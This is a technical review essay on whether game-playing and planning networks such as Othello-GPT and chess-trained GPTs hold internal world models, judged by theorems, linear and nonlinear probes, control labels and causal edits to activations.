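The same bound holds when the policy sees only partial or ambiguous observations of the state, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first action, the policy can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It must pick the branch that is more likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to track which state it is in or detect that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might also fail if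 slowness is penalised. This extension therefore doesn't support the claim that a policy must track a hidden state such as an Othello board.

A third result, proved only for policies that never randomise, needs much simpler goals. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as three openings in a row or one failure, whereas "at most seven openings in ten attempts" includes many alternatives because the openings can come in many orders. A perfect policy chooses three openings, which have probability 0.343, over one failure, which has probability 0.3, but chooses the failure over four openings, which have probability 0.240. These two choices place the valve's probability of opening between about 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error shrinks as $\log n/n$.

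### What a policy has to remember

Other theorems concern memory directly. In Nayebi's setup, the policy bets on whether a given sequence of actions would lead to a given observation. Suppose the probability that it would is 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. A policy whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so on average it wins half its bets, while a policy that distinguishes them can win 90%. Good average performance therefore limits how often memory can merge such histories. But these bets require the policy to make explicit predictions, which a legality test does not.

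Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, work with actions instead. Their agent sees the current state but not which of several sets of transition rules is in force. If any good policy must pass through a state where no single action is good enough under both of two sets of rules, a nearly optimal policy has to distinguish the two sets in memory. If some action is good enough under both, the policy may be able to ignore the difference. Even when memory must distinguish the two, Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions to show that the transition rules can be recovered from it.

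The same reasoning gives the minimum memory that perfect legality requires. A policy can treat a group of histories alike when choosing its next move if and only if at least one action is legal after all of them. If one intersection permits north and east and another permits north and west, a policy that goes north at both doesn't need to tell them apart. It does need to if one permits only east and the other only west. Three intersections that permit north and east, east and south, and south and north also require at least two memory states, because no direction is legal at all three, even though any two share one. A policy for a robot arm that may always hold still needs only one memory state. Perfect legality therefore requires a policy to store information about the state in some environments but not in others.

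### A model in the choices and a model in the network

The policy for the valve could be a table with eleven rows, one for each $k$ from 0 to 10, with "push" in the first seven and "pull" in the last four. The experimenter would still recover 0.7 from it, although the table neither contains that number nor computes it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove that a policy's choices encode a model, but not that the policy uses one to plan.

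Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network that succeeded at all of them would almost certainly have to compute its answers from something more compact than a table covering every goal. But the proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, and a table of that size is easy to store.

Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable network's activations must encode the model, because its choices are a function of its activations. But the information need not all be present at once. Locating the switch in the valve table takes the answers to at least two goals, so the activations during any single run might not contain 0.7. Extraction can also miss a model that exists. If a network encodes an accurate model of its world but plans badly, its choices will give a poor estimate of that model, and a probe of its activations might do better.

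*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "world model" in robotics for predictive models whose outputs support tasks such as control, planning or simulation. The valve table would not qualify, and it is not an implicit state model either.

The table below compares the original theorem's assumptions with a test of whether Othello-GPT chooses legal moves and a test of whether an instruction-following robot arm makes only permitted movements.

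| Assumption | Othello-GPT | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities | Met | Met only approximately, because positions are continuous and parts wear out |
| Every state can lead to every other | Met only if a new game follows each finished one, because discs never leave the board | Not met if the arm can break something irreparably |
| The policy observes the full state | Not met, because it receives only the moves | Usually not met, because objects hide one another |
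| The policy never chooses at random | Met if it always takes its top-ranked move | Depends on the policy |
| The policy receives different goals and acts on them | Not met | Met, if the instructions vary |
| The policy's success is close to the best possible on goals with several steps | Not tested | Not tested, because the score counts only permitted movements |

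## Reading the state from a policy's activations

The theorems work from a policy's choices alone. When the policy is a network, an experimenter can also train a probe on its activations. The procedure hardly varies from study to study:

1. Choose a layer, run the network on many histories, and save that layer's activations after each move.
2. Label every saved set of activations with the true state. For a board game, a short program replays the moves and supplies the labels. For a robot, they have to come from a simulator or extra sensors.
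3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test it on whole games that were not in its training data. Holding out single positions isn't enough, because successive positions in a game share most of their squares.
5. Repeat the exercise on an untrained copy of the network. Then return to the trained network and use control labels, which follow an arbitrary rule that the network had no reason to learn.

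The untrained copy serves as a baseline because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, so a probe can beat chance even when the network has learned nothing. Control labels show how much the probe can learn by itself.

### The Othello-GPT experiment

Li and colleagues used a network with eight layers, each of which represents a position as 512 numbers. They trained one copy on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on 80% of the championship data, a set of about 140,000 games between human players. On games outside the training data, the synthetic copy's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained one.

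To check for memorised games, a third copy was trained on 20 million games minus every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so recalling whole games cannot explain the score.

They then trained two kinds of probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe takes the 512 activations, $z$, computes one weighted sum for each of the three classes, $Wz$, and picks the class with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe first passes $z$ through a hidden layer, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest percentage of misclassified squares across all layers.

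| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear column looks better than it is when compared with a probe that always answers "empty", which would be wrong on 47% of squares. A probe that could tell exactly which squares are occupied but guessed their colour at random would misclassify half of the occupied squares, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes did little better than this, and occupancy, unlike colour, is already a linear function of the move list.

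The nonlinear probe is much more accurate, but an error rate of 1.7% per square still means about one wrong square per board. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get every square right on only $0.983^{64}\approx 33\%$ of boards, yet only one in 10,000 of the network's moves is illegal. Either the probe misreads some boards that the network represents correctly, or the squares it gets wrong often don't affect which moves are legal.

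### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the synthetic network and changed only the probe's labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% with the old labels.

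Relabelling can matter because a linear probe may be able to read whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" but not whether it is black or white. Let $u=1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, and let $v=1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours". The disc is black exactly when $uv=1$. Suppose the network stores $u$ and $v` as separate quantities. A linear probe can compute only $au+bv+c$, and to identify black discs this must be positive when $u$ and $v$ agree and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases of agreement gives $2c>0$, and adding the two cases of disagreement gives $2c<0$. No choice of weights can therefore recover the disc's colour, although a probe with a hidden layer can easily do so. According to *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe combined whose turn it is with whose disc it is.

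The new coding also suits the network's task, because the network uses the same weights to choose moves for both players. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and Nanda and colleagues found some that draw only on the current player's moves and others that draw only on the opponent's.

In the original experiment, Li and colleagues split their probe data at random by position and square, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets, which might have inflated the probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues removed this doubt by testing on 1,000 held-out games, where the nonlinear black-and-white probe still reached 98.7% accuracy.

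Their untrained baseline, which scored only 34% to 37%, is harder to accept. Always answering "empty" would score 53%, and a properly fitted probe should do no worse. Linear probes of an untrained network scored 71% to 73% in the original experiment, which is the fairer comparison.

### Whether the probe does the work

A powerful probe might compute the board instead of reading it from the policy's activations, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they gave the probe more hidden units, but a bigger probe could be better at either reading the board or computing it.

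Results from the untrained network give a partial answer. Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved its error on that network by only about one percentage point, so a probe of this size can't replay the game from an arbitrary encoding of the moves. But training might arrange the moves more conveniently, for instance as a separate list for each player, and the probe might then work out the state of the game from those lists.

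Linear probes give better evidence that the network, rather than the probe, computes the board state. The owner of a disc, like its colour, is not a linear function of the moves, so if a linear probe reads ownership almost perfectly, the network must have done most of the nonlinear computation. The accuracy of the mine-and-yours probe also rises from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% at the seventh, as one would expect if the network computed the board state in stages.

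The number of weights also matters, and a linear probe for the whole board has $512\times 64\times 3=98{,}304$. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fitted a more constrained probe, in which all the squares share one set of codes for their contents. It has 56,582 parameters and classified 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary linear probe, so the result does not depend on giving every square its own weights.

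Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the experimenter probes for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that represents the distance between two objects by its square, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. This representation is linear in the squared distance but not in the distance itself. In the Othello experiments, labelling the pieces black and white seemed the obvious choice, but it led to a misleading result.

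Control labels would test the probe more directly, but they have to be chosen carefully. An easy control assigns an arbitrary label to each of the 60 possible moves and trains the probe to predict the label of the latest move. A linear probe would probably succeed, because the latest move should be easy to read from the activations and 512 numbers are more than enough for a table with 60 entries. This would show that linear probes can memorise, but it would not weaken the board result, because no table with only 60 entries could give the state of the board.

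A more informative control would replay each move list under a false rule, such as discs flipping only along diagonals, and train a probe to predict the fictitious board. The score should count only squares where the true and fictitious boards differ, since the two agree on occupancy and on many colours. If this probe were as accurate as one trained on the true board, that would mean the probe was computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network's activations. The Othello and chess experiments mainly use an untrained network as their control, so they test this possibility less well than the others.

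### Legal moves before the board

If the network works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this. For each position, they found the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right. They also found the first layer at which the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones. (One can apply the network's final output step to an earlier layer to see what it would have chosen there.)

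In the first half of the game, the board appeared in the activations no later than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern persisted when the test required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make each move legal. The probe also became less accurate late in the game.

Their explanation is that an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so cruder cues may be enough, such as whether the square is at the edge or surrounded by the player's own discs. It isn't clear whether the network uses the board less because it has these cues, or relies on them because it computes the board poorly. Either way, a legal move at move 50 is weaker evidence of a board model than one at move 15, even in a network shown to contain such a model. The network still uses its board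 model to some extent late in the game, since edits to the model changed its moves there too.

### Human games and other networks

The Othello-GPT trained on championship games left open whether the board can be read from a network's activations only after training on a huge set of random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human games in the championship set. He trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the championship set. The networks processed the written record of each game one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and in a sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

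Linear probes trained on 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000 predicted which of 13 possible contents each square held. They were right for 99.6% of squares with the larger network's activations and 99.1% with the smaller's, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. The untrained score is this high because much of a chessboard is predictable. Training on human games can therefore also produce activations from which a linear probe can recover the board.

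Karvonen labeled pieces "mine" or "yours" but trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's. On White's turns, "mine" and "white" are the same label, so the probes would succeed whether the network coded pieces by color or as mine and yours. Their accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the chess network uses the mine-and-yours coding found in Othello-GPT.

The chess networks also encoded information about White's skill, which is not part of the state of the game. A probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Skill does not affect which moves are legal, but it helps predict which move a human will make. A network trained on human behaviour may represent anything that helps with that prediction, including things other than the state.

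Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the Othello work to seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic data, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, with or without pretraining on ordinary text. This convincingly replicates the legality score. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, far higher than if each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal.

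Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about internal representations is weaker than they claim. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without training probes on board labels, and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. But any two models that process the same move lists will have something in common, and high similarity does not show that they share a representation of the board. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games, models with that much training still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. High similarity between models that play so badly can hardly show that both track the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a model's representation of a square tends to be closest to that of a neighbouring square, but Williams's warning applies, because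 neighbouring squares are also associated in the move lists.

### Planners that can tell valid actions apart

The board-game networks learned only their game. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a general language model with nine billion parameters, to write plans. The plans were for stacking blocks into a target arrangement or delivering packages by aeroplane. Some models learned from optimal plans, some from random sequences of valid actions, and some from random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. Across the three groups, 97% to 100% of the plans for new problems contained only valid actions.

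For each test problem, Emami and colleagues stopped a valid plan at a random step, listed every possible next action and appended each in turn. To measure whether the model distinguished valid from invalid actions, they compared a linear probe on its activations over the appended action with the probability it gave that action.

More than 90% of the actions were invalid, so a probe could score 90% accuracy by rejecting everything. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of actions called valid that really are, with recall $R$, the share of valid actions that the probe finds:

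$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A probe that rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The validity probes scored close to 1 from the middle layers onwards for every kind of training data. But models trained on random sequences gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one in only about 81% of plans. The figure was about 29% for random sequences without repeated states, and about 9% for optimal plans. Models trained on optimal plans almost never wrote an invalid plan, and a probe could identify nearly every valid action from their activations, yet they gave most valid actions no higher probability than invalid ones.

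As in chess, this is probably partly because the training data contained only good actions. The probe may also be part of the explanation. It receives labelled examples of invalid actions, whereas the planner trained only on valid ones, so the probe may learn a distinction that the planner never uses. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the decoded information influences the plans, but they found that the validity probes still worked on problems with six to ten blocks. Models trained on random sequences had seen at most five blocks and reached none of the goals on these problems.

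Probes for the state itself were less successful. They perfectly detected whether the robot's hand was empty but did poorly on which block rested on which. This is odd, because lifting block A off block B is valid only if A is on B, and the validity probe classified such actions well. The state probes may have had too few positive examples, as the paper suggests. Or the model may compute this relation only when an action involves it, rather than keep a complete description of the stacks.

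### Decoding a broken rule

Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also reveal when a move breaks the rules. They distinguish three kinds of violation: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

The network first played 1,000 games by sampling moves according to its own probabilities. The reported probability of an illegal move reaches 7.1% near the end of the game. The caption describes this as a probability for the next move, but the method combines the risk over all moves so far as $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of an illegal move at step $t$. The 7.1% is therefore better understood as the chance of having broken a rule by that stage. Of the sampled games, 11.5% contained an illegal move, which works out at about 0.2% per move, roughly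 twenty times the error rate of the network's top choice.

To train probes on violations, Cao and colleagues took legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one. A linear probe on the activations at the replaced move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on occupied squares, even though checking for a repeated move would catch most of those violations.

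They also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $S$ is a detector's score for a move, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{illegal}}>S_{\text{legal}})+\tfrac12P(S_{\text{illegal}}=S_{\text{legal}})$$

for one illegal and one legal move drawn at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The legal-or-illegal probe reached 0.94.

A second detector needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, $d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert$, compares this with the usual distance at that point in a legal game, and averages over four steps on each side of the suspect move. The activations tended to move less than usual around violations. The AUROC was about 0.68, meaning that when a violation was paired with a legal move, the legal move looked more suspicious roughly a third of the time. The AUROC rose to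 about 0.75 when the activations were first passed through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. That was the best of eight designs compared on the same 500 games, so the figure may be slightly inflated.

AUROC does not depend on how rare violations are. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, the simpler detector caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 were illegal, only about one flagged move in 240 would actually be illegal. The detector also needs the three moves after a move to judge it. In these tests, those later moves came from the original game and might not have been legal on the altered board, so the detector may have responded partly to them.

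Even the supervised probe, which performs much better, doesn't show that the network applies the rules of the game. The probe reads activations after the network has received an illegal move, but to apply a rule, the network would have to use it before choosing its own move. The activations may reflect only that the move was unexpected. A spectator who had watched thousands of games without learning the rules would also be surprised by a disc in an odd place, and an observer could detect illegal moves from the spectator's face. A network made of many local rules could react in the same way, and the labels used to classify its reaction as "illegal" come from the experimenter's program.

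Another test in the same paper shows more directly that the decoded board changes as the rule for flipping discs requires. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 positions with two legal moves, one that flips exactly one disc and one that leaves that disc alone. After the first move, the probe decoded the disc as belonging to the other player. The log-odds differed by about 14 from those after the second move, a factor of about a million in the odds. Nanda and colleagues had also found that a linear probe could identify the discs flipped by the latest move, with an F1 score of 0.97.

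The network may rebuild much of the position from the move list each time it predicts a move. It has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it can't simply carry the board forward and update it once per move.

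## Testing whether the decoded state drives the action

A decodable board may still play no part in the network's choice of moves, and interventions can test whether it does. The test usually goes like this:

1. Run the network on a history and record the probability it gives to each move.
2. Choose one square, suppose that its content were different, and work out which moves would be legal on the altered board. Keep only cases where the legal set changes.
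3. Edit the activations until the probe reports the altered board.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and compare the network's moves with the legal sets of both boards.
5. Repeat with an edit of the same size in a random direction.

The last step is to repeat the test with a random edit of the same size, as a control. Any large enough edit to a network's activations may disrupt it, so a change in its moves is little evidence that the decoded state drives them unless the random edit fails to produce the same change.

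### One disc and three moves

After the opening E3, D3, White has discs on D3, D4 and D5, and Black has discs on E3, E4 and E5. It is Black's turn, and the legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. If an edit makes the probe decode the disc on D4 as black, C4 becomes illegal on the decoded board, because that move trapped only the disc on D4. D2 and D6 become legal, because they trap the discs on D3 and D5, respectively, against the one on D4. The other four moves remain legal.

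So a network that uses its board should drop C4, add D2 and D6, and keep the other four moves. Damage could explain the loss of C4, but it would be unlikely to add D2 and D6 as well. The network also can't have memorized which moves usually follow this position, because no game can reach it. Only one two-move game puts discs on D3 and E3, and in that game White's move turns D4 white.

Li and colleagues score such a test by taking the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They count the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it. These two counts are always equal, because the list has as many moves as there are legal moves. Here $N$ is 6, so a network that ignored the edit would list the five moves that are legal on the real board and some sixth move. If the sixth were neither D2 nor D6, the network would make four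 errors, with two moves wrongly included and two wrongly left out.

### Edits to Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues edited the activations with the probe's own loss function, $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the probe's output $p(z)$ differs from the altered board $B'$. They repeatedly moved the activations $z$ a small step, of size $\alpha$, in the direction that reduces this loss:

$$z\leftarrow z-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(z),B')}{\partial z}.$$

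They did this for 2,000 altered boards, half of which no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with a single addition at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square. The table gives the average number of errors per case.

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
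| Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Added direction, disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added direction, disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Added direction, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracted "just flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that the network made no mistake on at least 94% of the reachable boards. For the unreachable boards, the figure is at least 97%. The probe's training labels gave the contents of squares but no information about legal moves, so the later layers must have computed the new moves from the edited board. The last row is weaker evidence, because removing the direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move only partly restores the moves that would have been legal without the flip.

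Neither experiment included a random-direction control. The omission hardly matters with errors this low, because a random push would have to produce the right new moves repeatedly to do as well.

Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at five successive layers. In one case they print, the probe again decoded the disc's original colour one layer after the first edit. The edit changes only the activations at the latest move, and attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, where the old board is intact. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) largely removes the worry that so many edits, some close to the output, simply force the answer. In its Othello network, a single edit about halfway through was enough, and it worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. Single edits in the last few layers failed.

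Edits can also show which squares a move depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's most probable move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected given that the players were trying to win.

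### The same test in chess

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried nearly 500,000 interventions on a 12-layer network trained on human chess games. They took the square the network ranked first, which typically held the piece it was about to move, and subtracted the probe's direction for the piece there. If the edit worked, the network should have chosen as if that piece were gone.

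The network's total probability on moves that are legal without the piece rose from 41% before the edit to 89% after it. The paper's abstract calls the second figure, rounded down to 88%, a success rate, but it is an average probability rather than a share of successful edits. The network gives 99.7% to legal moves on real boards, so the edit closed about four-fifths of the gap.

The clearest random-direction control in this literature shows that the direction of an edit matters. Random edits of the same length as the probe's edits left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe's edits left it unchanged 0.05% of the time.

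But the main test is easier to pass than the Othello one, because an edit that stopped the network from moving the piece but left the piece on its internal board would score just as well. A single worked example is more convincing. After White's pawn moves to e4 and Black's to d5, the network gives a 75.8% probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture. Davis and colleagues edited four squares of the internal board so that Black's d-pawn was back on its starting square and a different black pawn blocked the e4 pawn, which was still there but had no legal move. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the pawn from d2.

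Weak edits did nothing, and edits about ten times stronger than the chosen setting produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edit strength should fall exponentially as the move list grows to keep the outputs valid. The direction of the edit also matters, since directions that Davis and colleagues obtained from sparse autoencoders barely improved on making no edit.

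### A board that is readable but does nothing

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used a linear probe to read the Othello board even from a one-layer network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that the shallow networks did not use this board representation to choose moves. In the deeper networks, they report, editing it changed the moves only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

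Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and on three simpler variants. In two of the variants, a player may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own. Trapped discs keep their colour in two variants as well, so the two changes overlap.

They also tried a third kind of edit, which uses an inverse map, a small network trained to predict activations from boards. The edit replaces the model's activations with those the inverse map predicts for the altered board. The scores below cover only the squares whose legality changes, and run from −1, when the model's move predictions still fit the original board, to +1, when they fit the altered one. Probe skill is the share of a trivial baseline's errors that the linear probe avoids.

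| Rules | Probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In the last variant, the probe decodes every disc's colour correctly, but every edit fails. Without flips, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. The probe can therefore recover the colours from which squares are occupied, even in an untrained network, and the trained network does not need to represent colour separately. This shows that a probe can decode a property perfectly even when the decoded property has no causal effect on the network's output.

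The third row is harder to interpret. The legal moves do depend on colour, and the network predicts them almost as well as possible, so it must use colour information somehow, yet none of the edits work. The network may use the move list to find squares next to its own earlier moves, without using the board. Changing the board at the latest move would not affect this calculation. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, it scored +0.86, but the same map failed on turns when the other player was to move.

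A successful edit is good evidence that the network uses the state, but a failed edit is weak evidence against this, because the probe may have found the wrong directions. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, raise a related objection to edits built on trained probes and propose deriving the edit from the network's own output instead. That may control a network more reliably, but it wouldn't help answer the question here, because an edit designed to make the network output D6 will do so whether or not the network represents the board.

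### Many local rules

The edits show little about how the network computes the board. The unit that fits the rule about A4 and B4 comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Lin and colleagues. Their best guess is that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering only a small part of it. The rules push the estimate for a square up or down, and the estimate can swing back and forth from one layer to the next. They could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm.

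*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules systematically by fitting small decision trees that predict a unit's activity from the board. These trees describe roughly half of the 2,048 units in one layer well, including units that respond when a particular diagonal move becomes legal. Switching off the units for one pattern worsens the network's predictions for that pattern several times as much as for others.

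Whether this is the alternative to a state model, as people often present it, depends on which part of the computation the rules perform.

Exactly 960 patterns on an Othello board make a move legal, one for each combination of empty starting square, direction and length of trapped run that fits. A network with one unit per pattern would compute the legal moves from the board perfectly, and a single layer has room for all of them. Local rules work as well as any here because the rules of the game are themselves a list of local conditions. A reader commenting on Lin and colleagues' report similarly suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this kind of network can do, since it isn't obvious that applying a general rule in many places would take fewer resources than writing out the conditions for each square.

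The step from the move list to the board is different because a disc's colour can depend on the order of moves all over the board, and no short list of patterns in the moves covers every case. If the network fails on an unusual game, the error probably starts in this step.

Othello-GPT might instead use rules that map past moves directly to legal moves, without using the board state. The board decoded from its activations would then be a by-product, and editing it would not change the predicted moves. In standard Othello the edits do change them, which is strong evidence against this explanation. It may still be partly true late in the game, when Othello-GPT sometimes computes the legal moves before it computes the correct board.

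Training one network on several sets of rules provides more evidence that the board is a separate stage. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on several variants of Othello. According to Brodjian and colleagues' summary, the network represents the board in largely the same way for all of them, and a probe trained on one variant can be used to edit the board representation in another. We would expect this if different rules operated on a shared board, but not if each variant had its own rules for predicting moves directly from earlier moves.

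Local rules that compute a board are therefore one way to build a state representation. They cast doubt on the fourth claim, that the network models how an action changes the state, because a network can contain thousands of rules for what is on D4 now without containing anything that corresponds to "this move flips that disc".

### Computing a state without updating it

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, but a network can reach the same state in fewer steps. Let $\delta_a$ be the function that takes each state to the one that follows action $a$. The state after $T$ actions is

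$$s_T=(\delta_{a_T}\circ\cdots\circ\delta_{a_2}\circ\delta_{a_1})(s_0).$$

These functions must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. The first can be combined with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and the results can be paired again until one function is left. Sixty moves take six rounds, because six rounds can combine up to $2^6=64$ functions. Some worlds need even fewer rounds. The state of a light switch depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even, so counting the presses is enough to find it without following the light.

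Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in this way, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. They also found that ordinary training produces such shortcuts, but that these tend to break on inputs unlike the training data.

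The theorem probably doesn't explain Othello-GPT, because its general construction needs a network whose width grows with the number of states, and Othello has far too many. A network that tracks the game in eight layers must use the structure of the board, such as the fact that a move affects only the lines through one square. The theorem does refute the argument that a network with too few layers to replay the game can't be computing the true state.

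A shortcut network rebuilds the whole board from the list of moves each time it has to move. The usual edits can't distinguish it from a network that updates the board move by move, because their effect is tested only on the next move. When the network has to move again, it processes the original game again, and most of the edit is lost. Brodjian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their tests, and had to rewrite the move history to make an edit last.

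### Contrary evidence from chess

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their 24 chess networks the decoded board plays no causal part in choosing moves. Their main argument uses gradients. They took the activations at the last layer, which feed both the board probe and the part of the network that predicts moves. One gradient, $g_B$, is the direction in which changing the activations would most quickly increase the probe's error. The other, $g_M$, is the same for the move predictor. The cosine distance between them is

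$$1-\frac{g_B\cdot g_M}{\lVert g_B\rVert\,\lVert g_M\rVert},$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. If the move predictor relied on the decoded board, Balogh and Jelasity reason, the two directions should have something in common.

The last layer is a bad place to test whether the decoded state drives the action. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, $b$ for a fact about the board and $m$ for the evidence in favour of a move. An earlier layer computed $m$ from $b$ and left $b$ in place. At the last layer, the probe reads only $b$ and the move predictor reads only $m$, so their gradients are perpendicular, even though the move depends entirely on $b$. One would see this dependence only by changing $b$ before the layer that computes $m$.

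In the Othello network of Brodjian and colleagues, editing the decoded board changes the network's moves when the edit is made around the middle layers, but not near the end. This seems to be because the network has already used the board to work out the legal moves by then. Testing only the last layer would probably have led to the wrong conclusion that the decoded board doesn't affect the moves.

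A chess network's error in predicting a human move comes mostly from uncertainty about which of several legal moves the player chose. The direction that would reduce this error relates to the player's intentions. Even at the right layer, there is no particular reason for it to match the direction that would correct the network's representation of the board, especially if that representation is already correct.

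Distances this close to 1 are also less extreme than they look. Each set of activations has 768 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$ in size. It can be positive or negative, so averaging over 10,000 games would bring the distance for random directions extremely close to 1. The lowest distance, 0.966, came from the network trained on ordinary human games and therefore probably reflects a real but slight alignment.

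Balogh and Jelasity's second piece of evidence is that training a network to output the board as well as predict moves hardly made it play more legally. After ordinary openings, hostile opponents could still force illegal moves about as often as before, although the extra training helped somewhat after long random openings. This is fair evidence against the idea that teaching a network the board would make it play legally. But the extra training only requires the board to be readable at the last layer, and the network can meet that requirement by carrying a copy of the board there without changing how it picks moves.

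Their most telling result came from letting an opponent choose moves that made the probe misread the board as badly as possible, then examining the illegal moves the network made in reply. In the 12 networks trained on at least eight million games, only 2% to 19% of those moves were legal on the board the probe decoded. (The paper's text states the reverse, but only the figure caption's version fits the paper's argument.) So in most cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the illegal move the network made.

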